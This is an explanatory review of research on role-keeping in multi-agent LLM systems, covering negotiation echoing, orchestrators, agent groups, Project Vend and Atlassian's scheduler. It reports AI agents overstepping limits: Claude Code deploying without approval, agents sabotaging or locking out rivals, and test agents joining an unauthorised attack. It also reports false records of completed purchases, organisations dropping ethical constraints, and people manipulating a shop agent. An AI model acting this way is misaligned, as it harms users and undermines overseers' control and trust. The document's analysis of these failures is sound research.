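Shekkizhar and colleagues say that the reminders disrupted the conversation and often increased the confusion, although they give no rate. They add that the reminders came after the agent had written its message, so they could only try to repair an existing echo. The `role` field, by contrast, appears before every message and is hidden from the partner. The failure of their version is therefore weak evidence about reminders in general. A hidden note placed just before the agent replies would be much closer to the method that worked.

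### Trained to be the assistant

Shekkizhar and colleagues favour the explanation that echoing comes from training. Companies train chat models to act as helpful assistants, so the models see far more examples of serving a customer than of being one. This would explain why customer agents echoed more than seller agents. However, the comparison isn't fair, because the researchers tried 22 versions of the customer but chose three models for the sellers that they describe as low-echoing.

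*Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence. In one test, run 2,000 times per model, the model played a user who asks a multiple-choice question. The assistant replied that it didn't know and asked the user for the answer. A model that stays in the user's role should not supply it, since the user asked the question. In a second test, the assistant failed to answer an open question and suggested doing something else, and the model playing the user had to stick to its original goal.

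| Model playing the user | Kept the user's role | Kept its own goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 38.9% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 80.2% | 88.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained as an assistant | 63.3% | 78.1% |
| UserLM-8b, trained as a user | 94.0% | 94.7% |

The last two rows are the most informative because both models started from the same Llama 3 8B base model. Meta trained one to be an assistant, while Naous and colleagues trained the other on what people wrote in about 344,000 conversations with ChatGPT. Because of this difference in training, the second model kept to the user's role about 31 percentage points more often. Another model trained to play the user kept to the role 98% of the time.

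The test covers only one reply to one slightly odd request, and a cooperative person who happened to know the answer might also have given the answer. It also doesn't predict echoing in negotiations very well. Llama 3 8B gave away the answer in more than a third of tests, but its successor, Llama 3.1 8B, echoed in only 11.5% of the commercial conversations at Salesforce.

Training as an assistant also can't easily explain flips in the opposite direction. In CAMEL, the assistant was sometimes the first to switch roles and start giving orders.

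### Accommodation and the length of the conversation

A related explanation is that models are too accommodating, so an agent trying to please its partner may take over part of the partner's work. The second test by Naous and colleagues supports this, since GPT-4o dropped its own goal in 29% of cases when the assistant suggested something else. The researchers think this happens because assistants tend to agree with whoever they are talking to.

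The reasoning that Shekkizhar and colleagues collected from echoing agents suggests the same conclusion. While acting as a hotel customer, Gemini 2.5 Pro planned to report details "back to the user to keep things flowing". The "user" could only be the hotel agent or the absent person who wanted the room, and the model didn't distinguish between them. This is weak evidence, however, because Shekkizhar and colleagues found that such reasoning often seemed to justify a decision the model had already made.

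Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, examined a model's internal activations instead. They took 720 real conversations and had Qwen 3.5 9B reflect on each one twice, first as the user and then as the assistant. The average difference between the activations in the two cases gave them a "user direction". This direction was consistently but not strongly opposed to most of the traits they associated with assistants, above all being accommodating, rational and cooperative.

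Adding the user direction to the model's activations made its messages shorter and less formal. When Jeong and colleagues had the model predict whether a real user would give up on a conversation early, it predicted this in 48% of cases normally and 67% with the strongest push. But it hardly improved at predicting when the user would leave, and strong pushes led to exaggerated behaviour. So the model seems to represent "user" and "helpful assistant" as partly opposed, but nobody has yet shown that a push towards one reduces echoing in a negotiation.

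Their study also gives some support to the third explanation, that an agent's role weakens as its partner's text takes up more of its context. Over many turns of simulated conversation, the model's activation along the user direction declined. The late onset of echoing in the Salesforce results fits this explanation, but it also fits the idea that echoing belongs to the closing stage of a deal. The results for GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 don't fit the third explanation well, because on the few occasions when these models echoed, they did so around turns 3 and 4.

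### The same history with different labels

In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) kept the role descriptions the same and changed how each agent saw the conversation. They paired a client, whose written persona included an age, occupation, worry and mood, with a responder that acted as an adviser. They tested all nine combinations of GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen-Plus in the two roles.

In the ordinary version, the software gave the client agent one running transcript with standard role labels. Luo and Laban argue that this is ambiguous because the same line is "mine" for one agent and "yours" for the other. Chat models usually work with only two roles, user and assistant. If a shared transcript labels the adviser as the assistant, the client agent may continue in the adviser's voice when it writes the next assistant message.

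In the new version, the software stored each message under the name of its author and relabelled the transcript for each reader:

| Author of the message | Label the client sees | Label the responder sees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Client | SELF | PARTNER |
| Responder | PARTNER | SELF |

The words and their order stayed the same, as did the personas and models. Luo and Laban ran 150 conversations for each comparison, with up to 20 messages in each. With the ordinary transcript, human reviewers found echoing in these shares of a sample:

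| Client's model | With GPT-4o mini | With DeepSeek V3.2 | With Qwen-Plus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 82% | 63% | 57% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 12% | 41% | 24% |
| Qwen-Plus | 9% | 33% | 19% |

With the new labels, they found none in any of the nine combinations. The paper is inconsistent about whether people read all of these conversations or only those that a judge model had flagged, so they may have missed a few cases. Even so, a fall from 82% to about zero is far larger than any drop the extra role text produced at Salesforce.

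It also counts against the simplest version of the third explanation, because the client's context contained just as much of its partner's text with the new labels as with the old ones. The amount of text may still matter, but it seems to matter mostly when the agent can't easily distinguish its partner's text from its own.

Relabelling is unlikely to eliminate echoing. The Salesforce agents echoed even though each already had its own version of the history, and the code for the reminders suggests that this version marked the agent's own messages as the assistant's. Their partner was probably labelled "user", however, and a model trained to serve users may react to that word. Running the hotel negotiation with the labels SELF and PARTNER would test this.

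The new labels did less to reduce drift. Luo and Laban regularly asked the client the same questions about its worries, emotions and motives, and measured how far its answers moved from those it gave before the conversation. The labels reduced most kinds of drift by a small to moderate amount, but made no reliable difference to drift in DeepSeek's motives. Some of the remaining change may be appropriate, since an anxious client could well feel calmer after good advice. The result still suggests that role adoption and drift are separate problems, and that a remedy for one may hardly affect the other.

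The experiment also gives a reason to be cautious about automatic judges. With the new labels, the judge model flagged echoing in 3% to 24% of conversations, but the human reviewers rejected every case.

### Who said what

Labels help only if the model relies on them. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) examined how models internally represent who is speaking, and found that when a text's style conflicts with its role label, the style affects that representation more. If an agent's earlier message sounds like a receptionist, the agent may therefore treat the receptionist's role as its own, despite the label. That would help explain why echoing tends to go uncorrected once it starts.

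An agent's memory system can also retrieve the wrong speaker's messages. In an example from *GroupMemBench* (2026), a member of a group chat asked about a request they had made, and the system retrieved three messages by another member who had written more on the subject. Each message included its author's name, but the system had searched by topic.

Mixing up speakers can have immediate consequences when the agent has permission to act. In *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code*, the programmer Gareth Dwyer describes asking Claude Code to preview an article and list the five worst errors. It found five typos, then wrote that they were all intentional and added "Please deploy." It then published the article. When Dwyer asked about this, it replied, "Ha, no that was your message!" This is role adoption, although no second agent was involved.

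Dwyer (2026), in *Claude mixes up who said what*, collected similar reports from others. In one, Claude asked itself whether to commit its progress and took the question as the user's approval. Dwyer first blamed the software around the model, which he thought was labelling the model's internal messages as the user's. Readers objected that the same thing happens with other models and interfaces, often when a conversation approaches the limit of the context window. The text that the software sent to the model would show who is right. If the software labelled "Please deploy" as the user's message, it was at fault and the model read the record correctly. These reports are anecdotes, and nobody knows how many sessions passed without such an error.

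*Mine or Yours?* (Xu, October 2026) tested a more extreme kind of sharing. It gave two copies of a model different private priorities, then gave one copy the other's key-value cache in place of ordinary text. This cache stores the results of the calculations a model makes as it reads. Some systems pass on caches in this way so that the receiving model doesn't have to reread everything.

When the partner's cache occupied the same positions as the receiver's own context, the receiver named its partner's priority as its own in about half of its answers. The cached text identified whose priority it was, but the receiver did no better than if it had ignored this. Placing the cache in front of the receiver's own context reduced these errors to 5% with Qwen3 4B, but only to 43% with Llama 3.1 8B. However, the receiver also correctly attributed the priority to its partner less often than before.

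The experiment shows that an agent can take in everything its partner knows and still lose track of which goal belongs to which agent. Both models are small, however, and few current agents exchange caches. A builder who checks only whether information arrives would miss this failure, just as a builder who only counts bookings would miss echoing.

### From negotiating peers to an orchestrator

The Salesforce agents had competing interests, and neither had authority over the other. An orchestrator and its subagents work towards the same goal, and an isolated subagent has little conversation in which to start echoing its partner. Carrying out instructions is also close to what its model learned in training. Echoing rates from negotiations therefore probably overstate the risk for such a subagent.

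The orchestrator may be more prone to echoing because it has to set the goal, give instructions and reject poor work, as a user normally does. GPT-4o abandoned the user's role in 61% of the tests by Naous and colleagues. An orchestrator that slipped into the assistant's role might start doing a subagent's work itself, or accept a weak report and thank the subagent for it. None of these studies measured how often that happens.

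Arrangements in which agents share a conversation, such as a handoff with the full history, come closer to the conditions in which agents echo. The results from SPASM suggest a simple precaution, which is to label each message with its author and tell each agent which messages are its own. Luo and Laban explain how their labels could extend to larger groups, but they tested only pairs with fixed roles.

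*MadAgents* (2026) reports one observation from a working orchestrator that shares a conversation history with a planner and a reviewer. When its developers added to that history the private reasoning of the agent the orchestrator had just called, the orchestrator repeatedly called the same agent with almost identical instructions instead of moving on to the next step. They fixed this by keeping each agent's reasoning out of the shared history. The developers don't say how often the repetition happened, and it isn't clearly a case of role adoption.

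## Assigned roles and a chief agent in large groups

Some systems run dozens of agents, too many for one orchestrator to brief in detail. A builder can let such a group organise itself, tell it which teams to form, or put one agent in charge. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes groups that built a computer game under each arrangement, and reports that the choice made little difference. The published results are not detailed enough to show whether a chief agent helped some groups and hindered others.

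### Three prompts for one game

The agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and each group shared a discussion forum and a code repository. Each group had 10 to 80 agents and ran on one of five models: Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview.

| Prompt | What it told the agents |
| --- | --- |
| Free teams | Form teams and work with each other |
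| Prescribed teams | Form certain types of team, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing |
| Chief executive | Take assignments from one agent, named as the CEO |

All three prompts led to bad games that ran at the wrong speed for people, had baffling interfaces, and were very hard to learn. Anthropic concludes that models have poor taste in games and still need a lot of human direction.

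If every game is bad, comparing them can't reveal much about the prompts. A chief-executive agent might have halved the wasted work without making the game any more fun to play. It also had no customers or sales from which to learn that the game was poor, unlike a chief-executive agent in a real shop.

The prompts were also much less detailed than a typical subagent's specification. The second prompt named types of team but apparently let the agents decide who joined which. The third gave one agent a title, but Anthropic does not mention any special permissions attached to it, such as the sole right to accept code changes. The experiment therefore provides some evidence about brief instructions on how to organise, but very little about detailed roles with enforced limits.

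### What the averages hide

Anthropic measured how well the agents coordinated, but its graphs average the results over the three prompts. If a group got 30% of its changes accepted with free teams, 50% with prescribed teams and 70% with a chief executive, the graph would show 50%, the same as if all three prompts had led to 50%.

The effect of a chief executive could also depend on the size of the group. With ten agents, one can probably keep track of everybody's work. With 80, the chief executive might become a bottleneck, or the group might be unable to coordinate without it. The averages can't distinguish these cases, and Anthropic gives no separate figures for the three prompts. It also doesn't report how often agents obeyed the chief executive or did work that belonged to another team.

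Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, made a more direct comparison, though with only five agents per team. A researcher, an analyst, a writer, a critic and a manager used product details and customer reviews to produce two reports on each of 43 gaming laptops. For one report, the manager could send work back at most twice, and for the other, it could only comment. The other four agents' role prompts, the tools and the model for each role stayed the same.

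The reports scored slightly higher when the manager could only comment. They averaged 4.72 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 4.62 when the manager had authority (p = 0.009), and were also a little clearer (p = 0.03). The laptop specifications in both sets of reports were equally accurate. Giving the manager authority increased token use by 51.5%.

The first drafts were equally good in both versions, so the loss seems to come from the revisions. Reports from teams whose manager had authority contained 53% more hedging words, such as "may" and "could". A judge that favors confident writing would mark these reports down, but a writer that hedges when it has little evidence is also less likely to state something made up as fact. Agachan and colleagues checked only facts such as the processor and the amount of memory, so their results don't show whether the extra hedging was justified. Authority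 also wasn't quite the only difference between the versions, because the manager that had it read the team's whole record instead of just the latest output, and its runs could last 15 steps instead of nine.

Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, tested larger groups on written tasks such as planning a change to a company's security systems. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, a group in which a coordinator assigned roles to 15 other agents scored 0.767 for quality on a scale from 0.25 to 1. A group of 16 agents that worked in a fixed order and chose their own roles scored 0.875. The gap was similar with DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5. But the whole advantage might come from extra information, because agents in the fixed order could read everything that earlier agents had finished, while the coordinator's agents worked in parallel from its plan.

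In a narrower comparison with eight agents, the effects were smaller and went in opposite directions. Groups on Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 3.5% higher when the agents chose their own roles than when the roles were fixed, but groups on GLM-5 scored 9.6% lower. Dochkina interprets this as a sign that weaker models need more structure. Two models are too few to establish that, and a language model did all the scoring. Still, if prescribed roles helped some of Anthropic's models and harmed others, averaging over the prompts would have hidden both effects.

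### Merged changes and shared code

The differences between models were much easier to see. In the game experiment, agents proposed changes to the shared code by opening pull requests, which others could review and merge into the main version. As groups grew from 10 to 80 agents, the share of pull requests that the agents merged fell, steeply so with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests (about 11 per agent) and Opus 4.6 opened 980 (about 12 per agent), but they closed few of them. The newer models merged most of theirs.

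Many of the older models' changes conflicted with one another, and the agents then abandoned them. Larger groups have far more opportunities for conflict, because ten agents form 45 possible pairs and 80 form 3,160.

Anthropic also measured code sharing, the extent to which agents worked on the same files. For one agent and one file, this is the proportion of the file that other agents wrote. The agent's overall score is an average across its files, in which the files it wrote most of count most. If w is the share of a file that the agent wrote itself, the definition amounts to:

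```text
code sharing = sum of w × (1 − w) / sum of w      (over all the agent's files)
```

An agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another would score (0.09 + 0.09) / 1.0 = 0.18, because it mostly worked alone. An agent that wrote 10% of each would score (0.09 + 0.09) / 0.2 = 0.9. An agent could also get a high score by making small, pointless edits to everybody else's files, so a high score means more when the group also merges most of its changes.

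Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but they avoided conflicts by hardly working together. The typical agent wrote nearly all of each file it worked on. Only Sonnet 5 had both a high merge rate and noticeably more sharing, though its level of sharing was still low.

Agents can work well when they keep to their own files. The engineers in the CAID coding system did better with separate copies, but they had a manager to plan the parts and merge the results. In the game groups, 80 agents could each finish a tidy file without anyone making sure that the files combined into a game worth playing.

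### Identical agents make identical choices

Large groups need some division of work partly because copies of a model tend to make the same choices. In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents on the same model started at the same time, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of changes to the code) called `mvp-game-loop`, though they could have picked almost any name. They had presumably also picked the same first job, a minimal playable version of the game.

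Agents also made similar choices in other experiments. When Anthropic asked each agent in a group to create something impressive, over half chose either a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic light) or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures even though they could talk to one another. In a writers' workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

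Anthropic's explanation is that agents differ only in their model, their context and the software around them. If all three are the same, the agents will act alike even when they have many options. People in the same position would probably make more varied choices, because they bring different experience and habits.

Assigned roles can reduce duplicated work, a benefit unrelated to expertise. If one agent has a specification for writing the combat rules and another has one for building the map, their contexts differ, so they are less likely to start the same job. A numbered list of tasks would work just as well, as would having the agents work in turn. In Dochkina's test of eight agents on GPT-4.1 mini, groups whose members chose roles simultaneously scored 0.503, while groups whose members chose in turn, after reading the work already done, scored 0.724. She attributes the lower score to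 agents picking the same roles.

Checking by a second agent is also less useful when the agents are similar. Suppose a model misreads a certain kind of contract 10% of the time. If three copies of the model made this mistake independently, all three would be wrong in one case in 1,000. If the contract's wording misled every copy in the same way, all three would be wrong in 100 cases in 1,000, and their agreement would look like confirmation. Telling one copy that it is a sceptical reviewer changes its context but doesn't remove the model's blind spots.

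Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, since they will have different histories and will not all be Claude models. That is reasonable for agents from different companies that meet in a market, but less reassuring for an orchestrator whose 20 subagents run on the same model and read the same project file.

### A decisive fact that only one agent knows

Copies of a model can also fail when they start with different information. Psychologists use "hidden-profile" tasks to study this problem in people. In these tasks, the facts that everyone knows favor the wrong choice, while facts that only individual members know favor the right one. In an invented example, four agents help the online shop choose between two warehouses. All four know that the northern one is cheaper, newer and closer to the courier, but only one knows that it floods every winter. The group will choose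 correctly only if that agent mentions the flooding and the others take it seriously.

Anthropic gave groups of four agents choices of this kind about hiring, investment and property. The agents discussed the options and then voted, and a group succeeded if the better option won a majority. Anthropic tested each model on 400 such decisions.

| Who decided | Correct decisions |
| --- | --- |
| Group on Mythos 5 | About 85% |
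| Groups on the other models | 17–36% |
| One agent with all the facts | Nearly 100% |

The groups failed because they did not bring the facts together. The decisions were not too hard, since a single agent with all the facts was almost always right. The low scores are also close to what random voting would give. If four agents each voted at random between two options, the right option would get at least three votes in five cases out of 16, or 31%. Some models scored lower, as one would expect if the shared facts drew them towards the wrong option.

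*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) uses the same comparison and treats the single agent's score as the best a group could achieve.

People have similar trouble. *Consilience* (2026) cites a meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, who found that human groups discussed facts everyone knew much more than facts only one member knew. These groups were also less likely to find the right answer than groups in which everyone had all the facts.

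A group can fail to use the flooding fact in two ways. The agent that knows it may never mention it, or may mention it once and then give in to the majority. The second failure resembles the accommodation that may cause echoing, except that the agent keeps its role and abandons only its evidence. Anthropic doesn't report how often each happened, although they need different remedies. Instructing agents to list every fact that might be relevant before giving an opinion could prevent the first failure, but it would do less for an agent that speaks up and is then outvoted by three others.

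Mythos 5's score shows that a model can do much better without a special arrangement. But even Mythos 5 chose wrongly about 15% of the time on decisions that a single informed agent nearly always got right.

### Agents as tools and agents as peers

These failures contrast with a remark near the start of Anthropic's article that agents can work together efficiently when they treat one another as tools, with well-defined inputs (prompts) and outputs (responses and files). The article adds that agents stumble when they have to treat one another as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

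On the warehouse question, an orchestrator could ask each of the four agents for every fact it has about the two buildings, then decide alone. That would put it in nearly the same position as the single agent with all the facts. The four subagents would work in isolation, so they would have no majority to give way to. This would still fail if a subagent summarised its facts and left out the flooding, so the output format in the brief would matter a great deal.

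The remark can be consistent with the game experiment, in which naming a chief executive provided a hierarchy but did not produce a better game, because the other agents were still not being used as tools. They ran for 12 hours and changed the same repository, and the chief's assignments presumably reached them as messages among many others, not as separate calls like those that start a subagent. Anthropic did not test the same game with an orchestrator and isolated subagents, so the contrast between tools and peers is plausible, but this experiment did not measure it.

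Its search for software vulnerabilities comes closer to such a test. In one arrangement, independent agents on Mythos Preview each examined an assigned part of the code. In the other, 45 agents with identical prompts used a forum and chose where to look themselves. The independent agents found 21 vulnerabilities with 6.5 million tokens, and the coordinating group found 266 with 27 million. About half of the group's findings were outside the core code, where Anthropic had confined the independent agents. Within the core code, the two arrangements found roughly the same number per token.

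They had only 12 findings in common, so each found things that the other missed. Here the assignment mainly controlled which code the agents covered. The agents in the group also specialised and built tools without being given roles. But this work suited them because one agent's mistake did not spoil another's results, whereas in a game a badly designed map can spoil everyone's work.

Contact between peers can also lead agents away from their assigned task. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's test agents joined an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face after communicating on a shared message board, according to Hindustan Times' *Over 700 AI agents exchanged thousands of messages in Hugging Face hack*. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson argues that a group does not necessarily have the safety properties of its members. That could be true even of a group with proper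 roles and an ordinary job.

### Consultancies and software teams made of agents

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this with two kinds of simulated organisation in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. The paper's original title, in April 2026, used "are" instead of "can be". The newer wording fits the results better, because the gap did not appear with every model.

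In the consultancy, managers oversaw the work, specialists analysed one area each, and interns did specific jobs such as searching the web. They communicated by email, and a communication director wrote the final proposal for the client. In the software team, a project manager split the task and assigned the parts to coders through tickets. Coders asked one another to approve their work.

The consultancy had ten assignments, each based on conduct that a US federal agency had taken action against. In one, a bank wanted higher profits from consumer loans, and its data showed that poorer customers and some minorities paid the most in fees and extended repayments. The software team worked on two systems, one that recommends news articles and one that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

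Each system got a business score and an ethics score, both between 0 and 1. Language models graded the consultancy's proposals, basing the ethics score on Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how its models should behave. Shen and colleagues scored the software by running the finished program. Its business scores came from article views and the cost per patient, and its ethics scores from the share of misinformation recommended and the share of sepsis cases missed.

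A single agent also did each task for comparison. In the consultancy, it received a list of the organisation's roles and instructions to simulate a discussion among them. This is a better baseline than most because the single agent and the organisation both had at least the names of the roles. The table shows how far the organisation's scores were above or below the single agent's.

| Setting | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
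| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consultancy | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News recommendations | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

With Opus 4.1, the organisations got better business results but behaved less ethically in all three settings. With Opus 4.5, the gap nearly disappeared in two settings but stayed the same for news recommendations. Sonnet 4 also showed large gaps, while the GPT models showed no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores with or without an organisation, and GPT-5 mini's organisations often failed because the agents could not format their emails correctly.

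Single agents refused the consultancy's assignments more often, and a refusal gets a very high ethics score. But with Opus 4.1, refusals explain only about 22% of the ethics gap. In a blind rating of 74 of the proposals, people also found the single agent's proposals more ethical (0.72 against 0.38), though only one person rated each proposal and the raters were not ethics specialists.

### What a narrow role leaves out

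After reading the transcripts, Shen and colleagues attributed much of the gap to the division of work. A single agent writing the whole loan proposal always considered whom it would hurt. In the organisation, agents with broad roles raised concerns, but agents with narrow ones, such as financial projections or web searches, generally did not. An agent asked to calculate revenue from repeated refinancing can do so perfectly without considering the family that refinances. The researchers found that agents tended to drop any requirement that their own brief did not mention.

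Some agents objected, but others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. The director could therefore receive a complete set of contributions from the agents that had no objection, without seeing the objections. This resembles the hidden-profile failure, except that the missing information is a warning rather than the decisive fact.

One pair of news systems shows how a requirement can get lost. The task required less than 5% misinformation among the top 50 articles. The single agent repeated that limit in its documentation and built a penalty for misinformation into its ranking, but 20% of its recommendations were still misinformation. In the software team, one agent wrote documentation that included the goal of minimising misinformation but gave the limit as 20%. Another wrote a ranking that put the articles most likely to be false at the top, and 88% of the recommendations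 were misinformation.

That ranking may have been a misunderstanding rather than a choice of views over truth. Sorting the most suspicious articles first would make sense in a list for human moderators, and a coder given only part of the task might have misread it as a request for one. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that coordination failures can show up as alignment failures. The result is the same for the user, but a misunderstanding calls for more context, while an agent that knowingly trades accuracy for views needs a firm limit.

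Review by other agents often didn't help. Reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the ticket without comparing the code with their own. In one run, a coder proposed an evaluation script that maximised misinformation, and the agent responsible for the ranking approved it, even though that agent's own algorithm was more balanced.

A chief agent made little difference here too. The researchers sampled 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents with different structures, including hierarchies and flat groups. Hierarchies scored slightly lower on both business and ethics than other structures, but the gap between organisations and single agents did not depend strongly on the structure. The content of the agents' prompts mattered more. The ethics score rose with the share of agents that had ordinary prompts instead of prompts that encouraged them to ignore ethics, although this is an extreme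 change of wording.

An agent can also follow a narrow brief too faithfully. Anthropic told each of three agents to rewrite the same program in a different language, without telling them about one another. The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and many sabotaged their rivals' work or locked them out. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce, but most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or not at all. Each agent had a clear task but didn't know that two others had conflicting ones, which a single sentence in each brief could have explained.

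For the news system, the equivalent would be copying the 5% limit into every ticket, along with a sentence about what the finished program is for. The transcripts suggest that this would help, but Shen and colleagues' comparison of organisations with single agents doesn't test it. A more dependable safeguard would be for the software to run the finished ranking on articles with known labels and reject it if misinformation exceeded 5%, regardless of which agent wrote the code or who approved it.

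## Orchestrators over long runs: a shop, a task scheduler and a simulation

The agents in Anthropic's game experiment worked for 12 hours, but a business needs its agents to keep to their roles for months, while customers argue with them and their records grow. There is little published evidence on runs of that length. The best-documented case is a small shop in an office, where the builders put a second agent in charge of the first.

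### Why the shopkeeper got a chief executive

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests agents by having them run businesses, opened a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. According to Anthropic, a single agent running Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, managed the stock and set the prices in the first phase. It lost money, and employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes well below cost.

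Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers the second phase, in which Claudius got a chief executive, an agent named Seymour Cash. In a June 2026 interview with the technology podcast Latent Space, Andon's founders said Seymour was added because Claudius behaved like a helpful assistant, and a helpful assistant says yes when asked "Can I get this for free?" They therefore prompted Seymour to be strict and to put profit first.

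Seymour had a tool for setting measurable targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss. Claudius had to report back in a channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service. One of Seymour's messages there contained two rules: "All financial decisions require CEO approval. No pricing under 50% margin." It also listed a quarterly revenue target of $15,000, revenue so far of $2,649.20 and a remaining gap of $12,287.25. The correct gap was $12,350.80, so Seymour, whose job was to watch the money, had made a small error of $63.55.

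Seymour set targets and ruled on requests but left most of the work to Claudius, so it was more of a supervisor than an orchestrator in the sense used here. This makes the case better evidence on whether an agent keeps to a strict role over a long run than on whether dividing the work helps.

### Fewer discounts, more refunds

After Seymour arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Seymour refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many.

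A refund gives up the whole price and a discount only part of it, so the extra refunds could outweigh the savings from fewer discounts. For example, if the shop had been giving 100 discounts of $4 and 20 refunds of $12 each month, cutting the discounts by 80% would save $320, but tripling the refunds would cost an extra $480. Anthropic doesn't publish the real amounts, so the net effect is unknown. Weekly losses became rare during the second phase, but Anthropic suspects the shop began to make money in spite of Seymour.

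The founders' account suggests how Seymour gradually became less strict. At first it defended the profit margins. Claudius would reply that a particular customer was in a difficult situation, Seymour would agree to an exception, and after enough of these exchanges the two held the same view. This resembles the accommodation that may cause echoing, although Seymour kept its title and continued to give orders.

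Anthropic's staff also sometimes woke to find that the two agents had been chatting all night about "eternal transcendence" instead of the business. The business was a small fridge in the corner of an office, but in one exchange Seymour celebrated $527 in revenue plus an "infinite pipeline across 4 continents", and Claudius confirmed the achievement in capital letters.

Lukas Petersson, one of the founders, thinks this happens because the two agents' context fills with their own messages instead of news from outside, and both revert to behavior they learned in training. That is plausible, but nobody has tested it. An experimenter could do so by letting the agents write to each other only after an order, a delivery or a customer's message. If the talk of transcendence stopped while the prompts stayed the same, the closed conversation would be the cause rather than weak wording.

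Anthropic eventually stopped the all-night rambling with "more aggressive prompting". This is some evidence that written instructions help, but Anthropic does not report how many such conversations occurred before and after the change.

Seymour ran on the same model as Claudius, and Anthropic notes that it had many of the same blind spots. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to go ahead. Another employee had to tell them that a US law from 1958 bans such contracts.

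### Procedures and tools in the same phase

Anthropic made several other changes to the shop, and judged some of them more useful than the chief executive.

| Change | Purpose | Reported result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chief-executive agent | Set targets and approve financial decisions | Fewer discounts and free items, more refunds and credits |
| Checking procedure | Make Claudius research the price and delivery time before quoting | Higher prices and longer waits, but more realistic ones |
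| Purchase costs in the inventory | Keep Claudius from selling at a loss | No separate figure |
| Payment links | Collect the money before ordering | No separate figure |
| Separate merchandise agent | Design and order clothing and other branded goods | Decent profits on many products |

Anthropic counts the checking procedure among its most effective changes. Like Seymour's role, it was a written instruction, but it told Claudius what to look up before answering, while Seymour's role mostly described an attitude to profit. Seymour had no better information about a customer's hard-luck story than Claudius did, but a supplier's price comes from outside the conversation, so the two agents can't change it by discussing it.

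The merchandise agent, Clothius, also did better than Seymour. Anthropic attributes this partly to a clear separation of roles, which let Claudius concentrate on food and drink. Clothius also had its own design tools, so the role text can't fully explain the result.

None of these changes was measured in isolation. The shop moved to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, its instructions changed, and the employees grew tired of pressing for discounts. The only figures for a single change concern Seymour, and even the 80% fall in discounts may be partly due to the better model and the employees' boredom.

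The *Wall Street Journal* newsroom later tested the set-ups from both phases. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that journalists there talked the agent into giving away its whole inventory, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish. This shows that determined people could easily manipulate the agent, which is a different problem from slow decline.

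### The same roles with newer models

By June 2026, a newer Sonnet model had made the arrangement work better. Seymour now handles new projects, such as a mystery box, and Claudius handles daily requests. The founders say that Claudius also quotes more sensible prices, so it needs a strict superior less. They give this account from memory, without figures, but it fits ChatDev's finding that the same role texts work much better with some models than with others.

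Some clashes remain. Seymour once told Claudius not to buy an item because Seymour would buy it. Claudius had already started the checkout and didn't read the message until after it had placed the order. Seymour complained that this was the third time Claudius had disobeyed. A lock that lets only one agent buy a given item would have prevented this, but a stricter specification wouldn't have, since Claudius didn't see the message in time.

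Andon now runs whole shops and cafés with a lead agent over subagents for procurement, customer messages and logistics, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*. Petersson claims that people could hardly do better than the vending-machine agent, though he has a company to promote. In a trial with about 25 journalists at *Fortune*, another Andon agent, Vendo, received dozens of requests at once. It lost track of several orders and recorded that it had obtained items when it hadn't. These false records are hallucinations in the sense used here, and they are particularly harmful because an agent that relies on its records has no reason to order the missing items. In the end, Vendo ordered everything the night before the event, and the items arrived just in time.

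### Atlassian's scheduler

Andon kept its supervising agent and waited for a better model, while Atlassian, which makes the task tracker Jira, stopped using a model for part of the supervisor's job.

Atlassian writes of its own coding agents that a single agent follows a detailed plan less reliably as its context fills. The company therefore divided the work among specialized agents, including one that maps the existing code, one that designs the interface and several that review the result. The agents first kept their plan in text files, but they attempted work out of order, nobody could measure progress, and an interrupted session was hard to resume.

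Atlassian also tried having one agent direct the others. It warns that the orchestrator can drift too, and that its mistakes then compound in every worker below it, but the article gives no example of a run in which this happened.

The solution was to put the plan on a Jira board and have a daemon, a small program that runs in the background, read it at regular intervals. Each unit of work is a ticket, and links between tickets record which ones must come first. One cycle goes as follows:

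1. The daemon reads the board.
2. It finds every ticket marked "To Do" whose prerequisites are all marked "Done".
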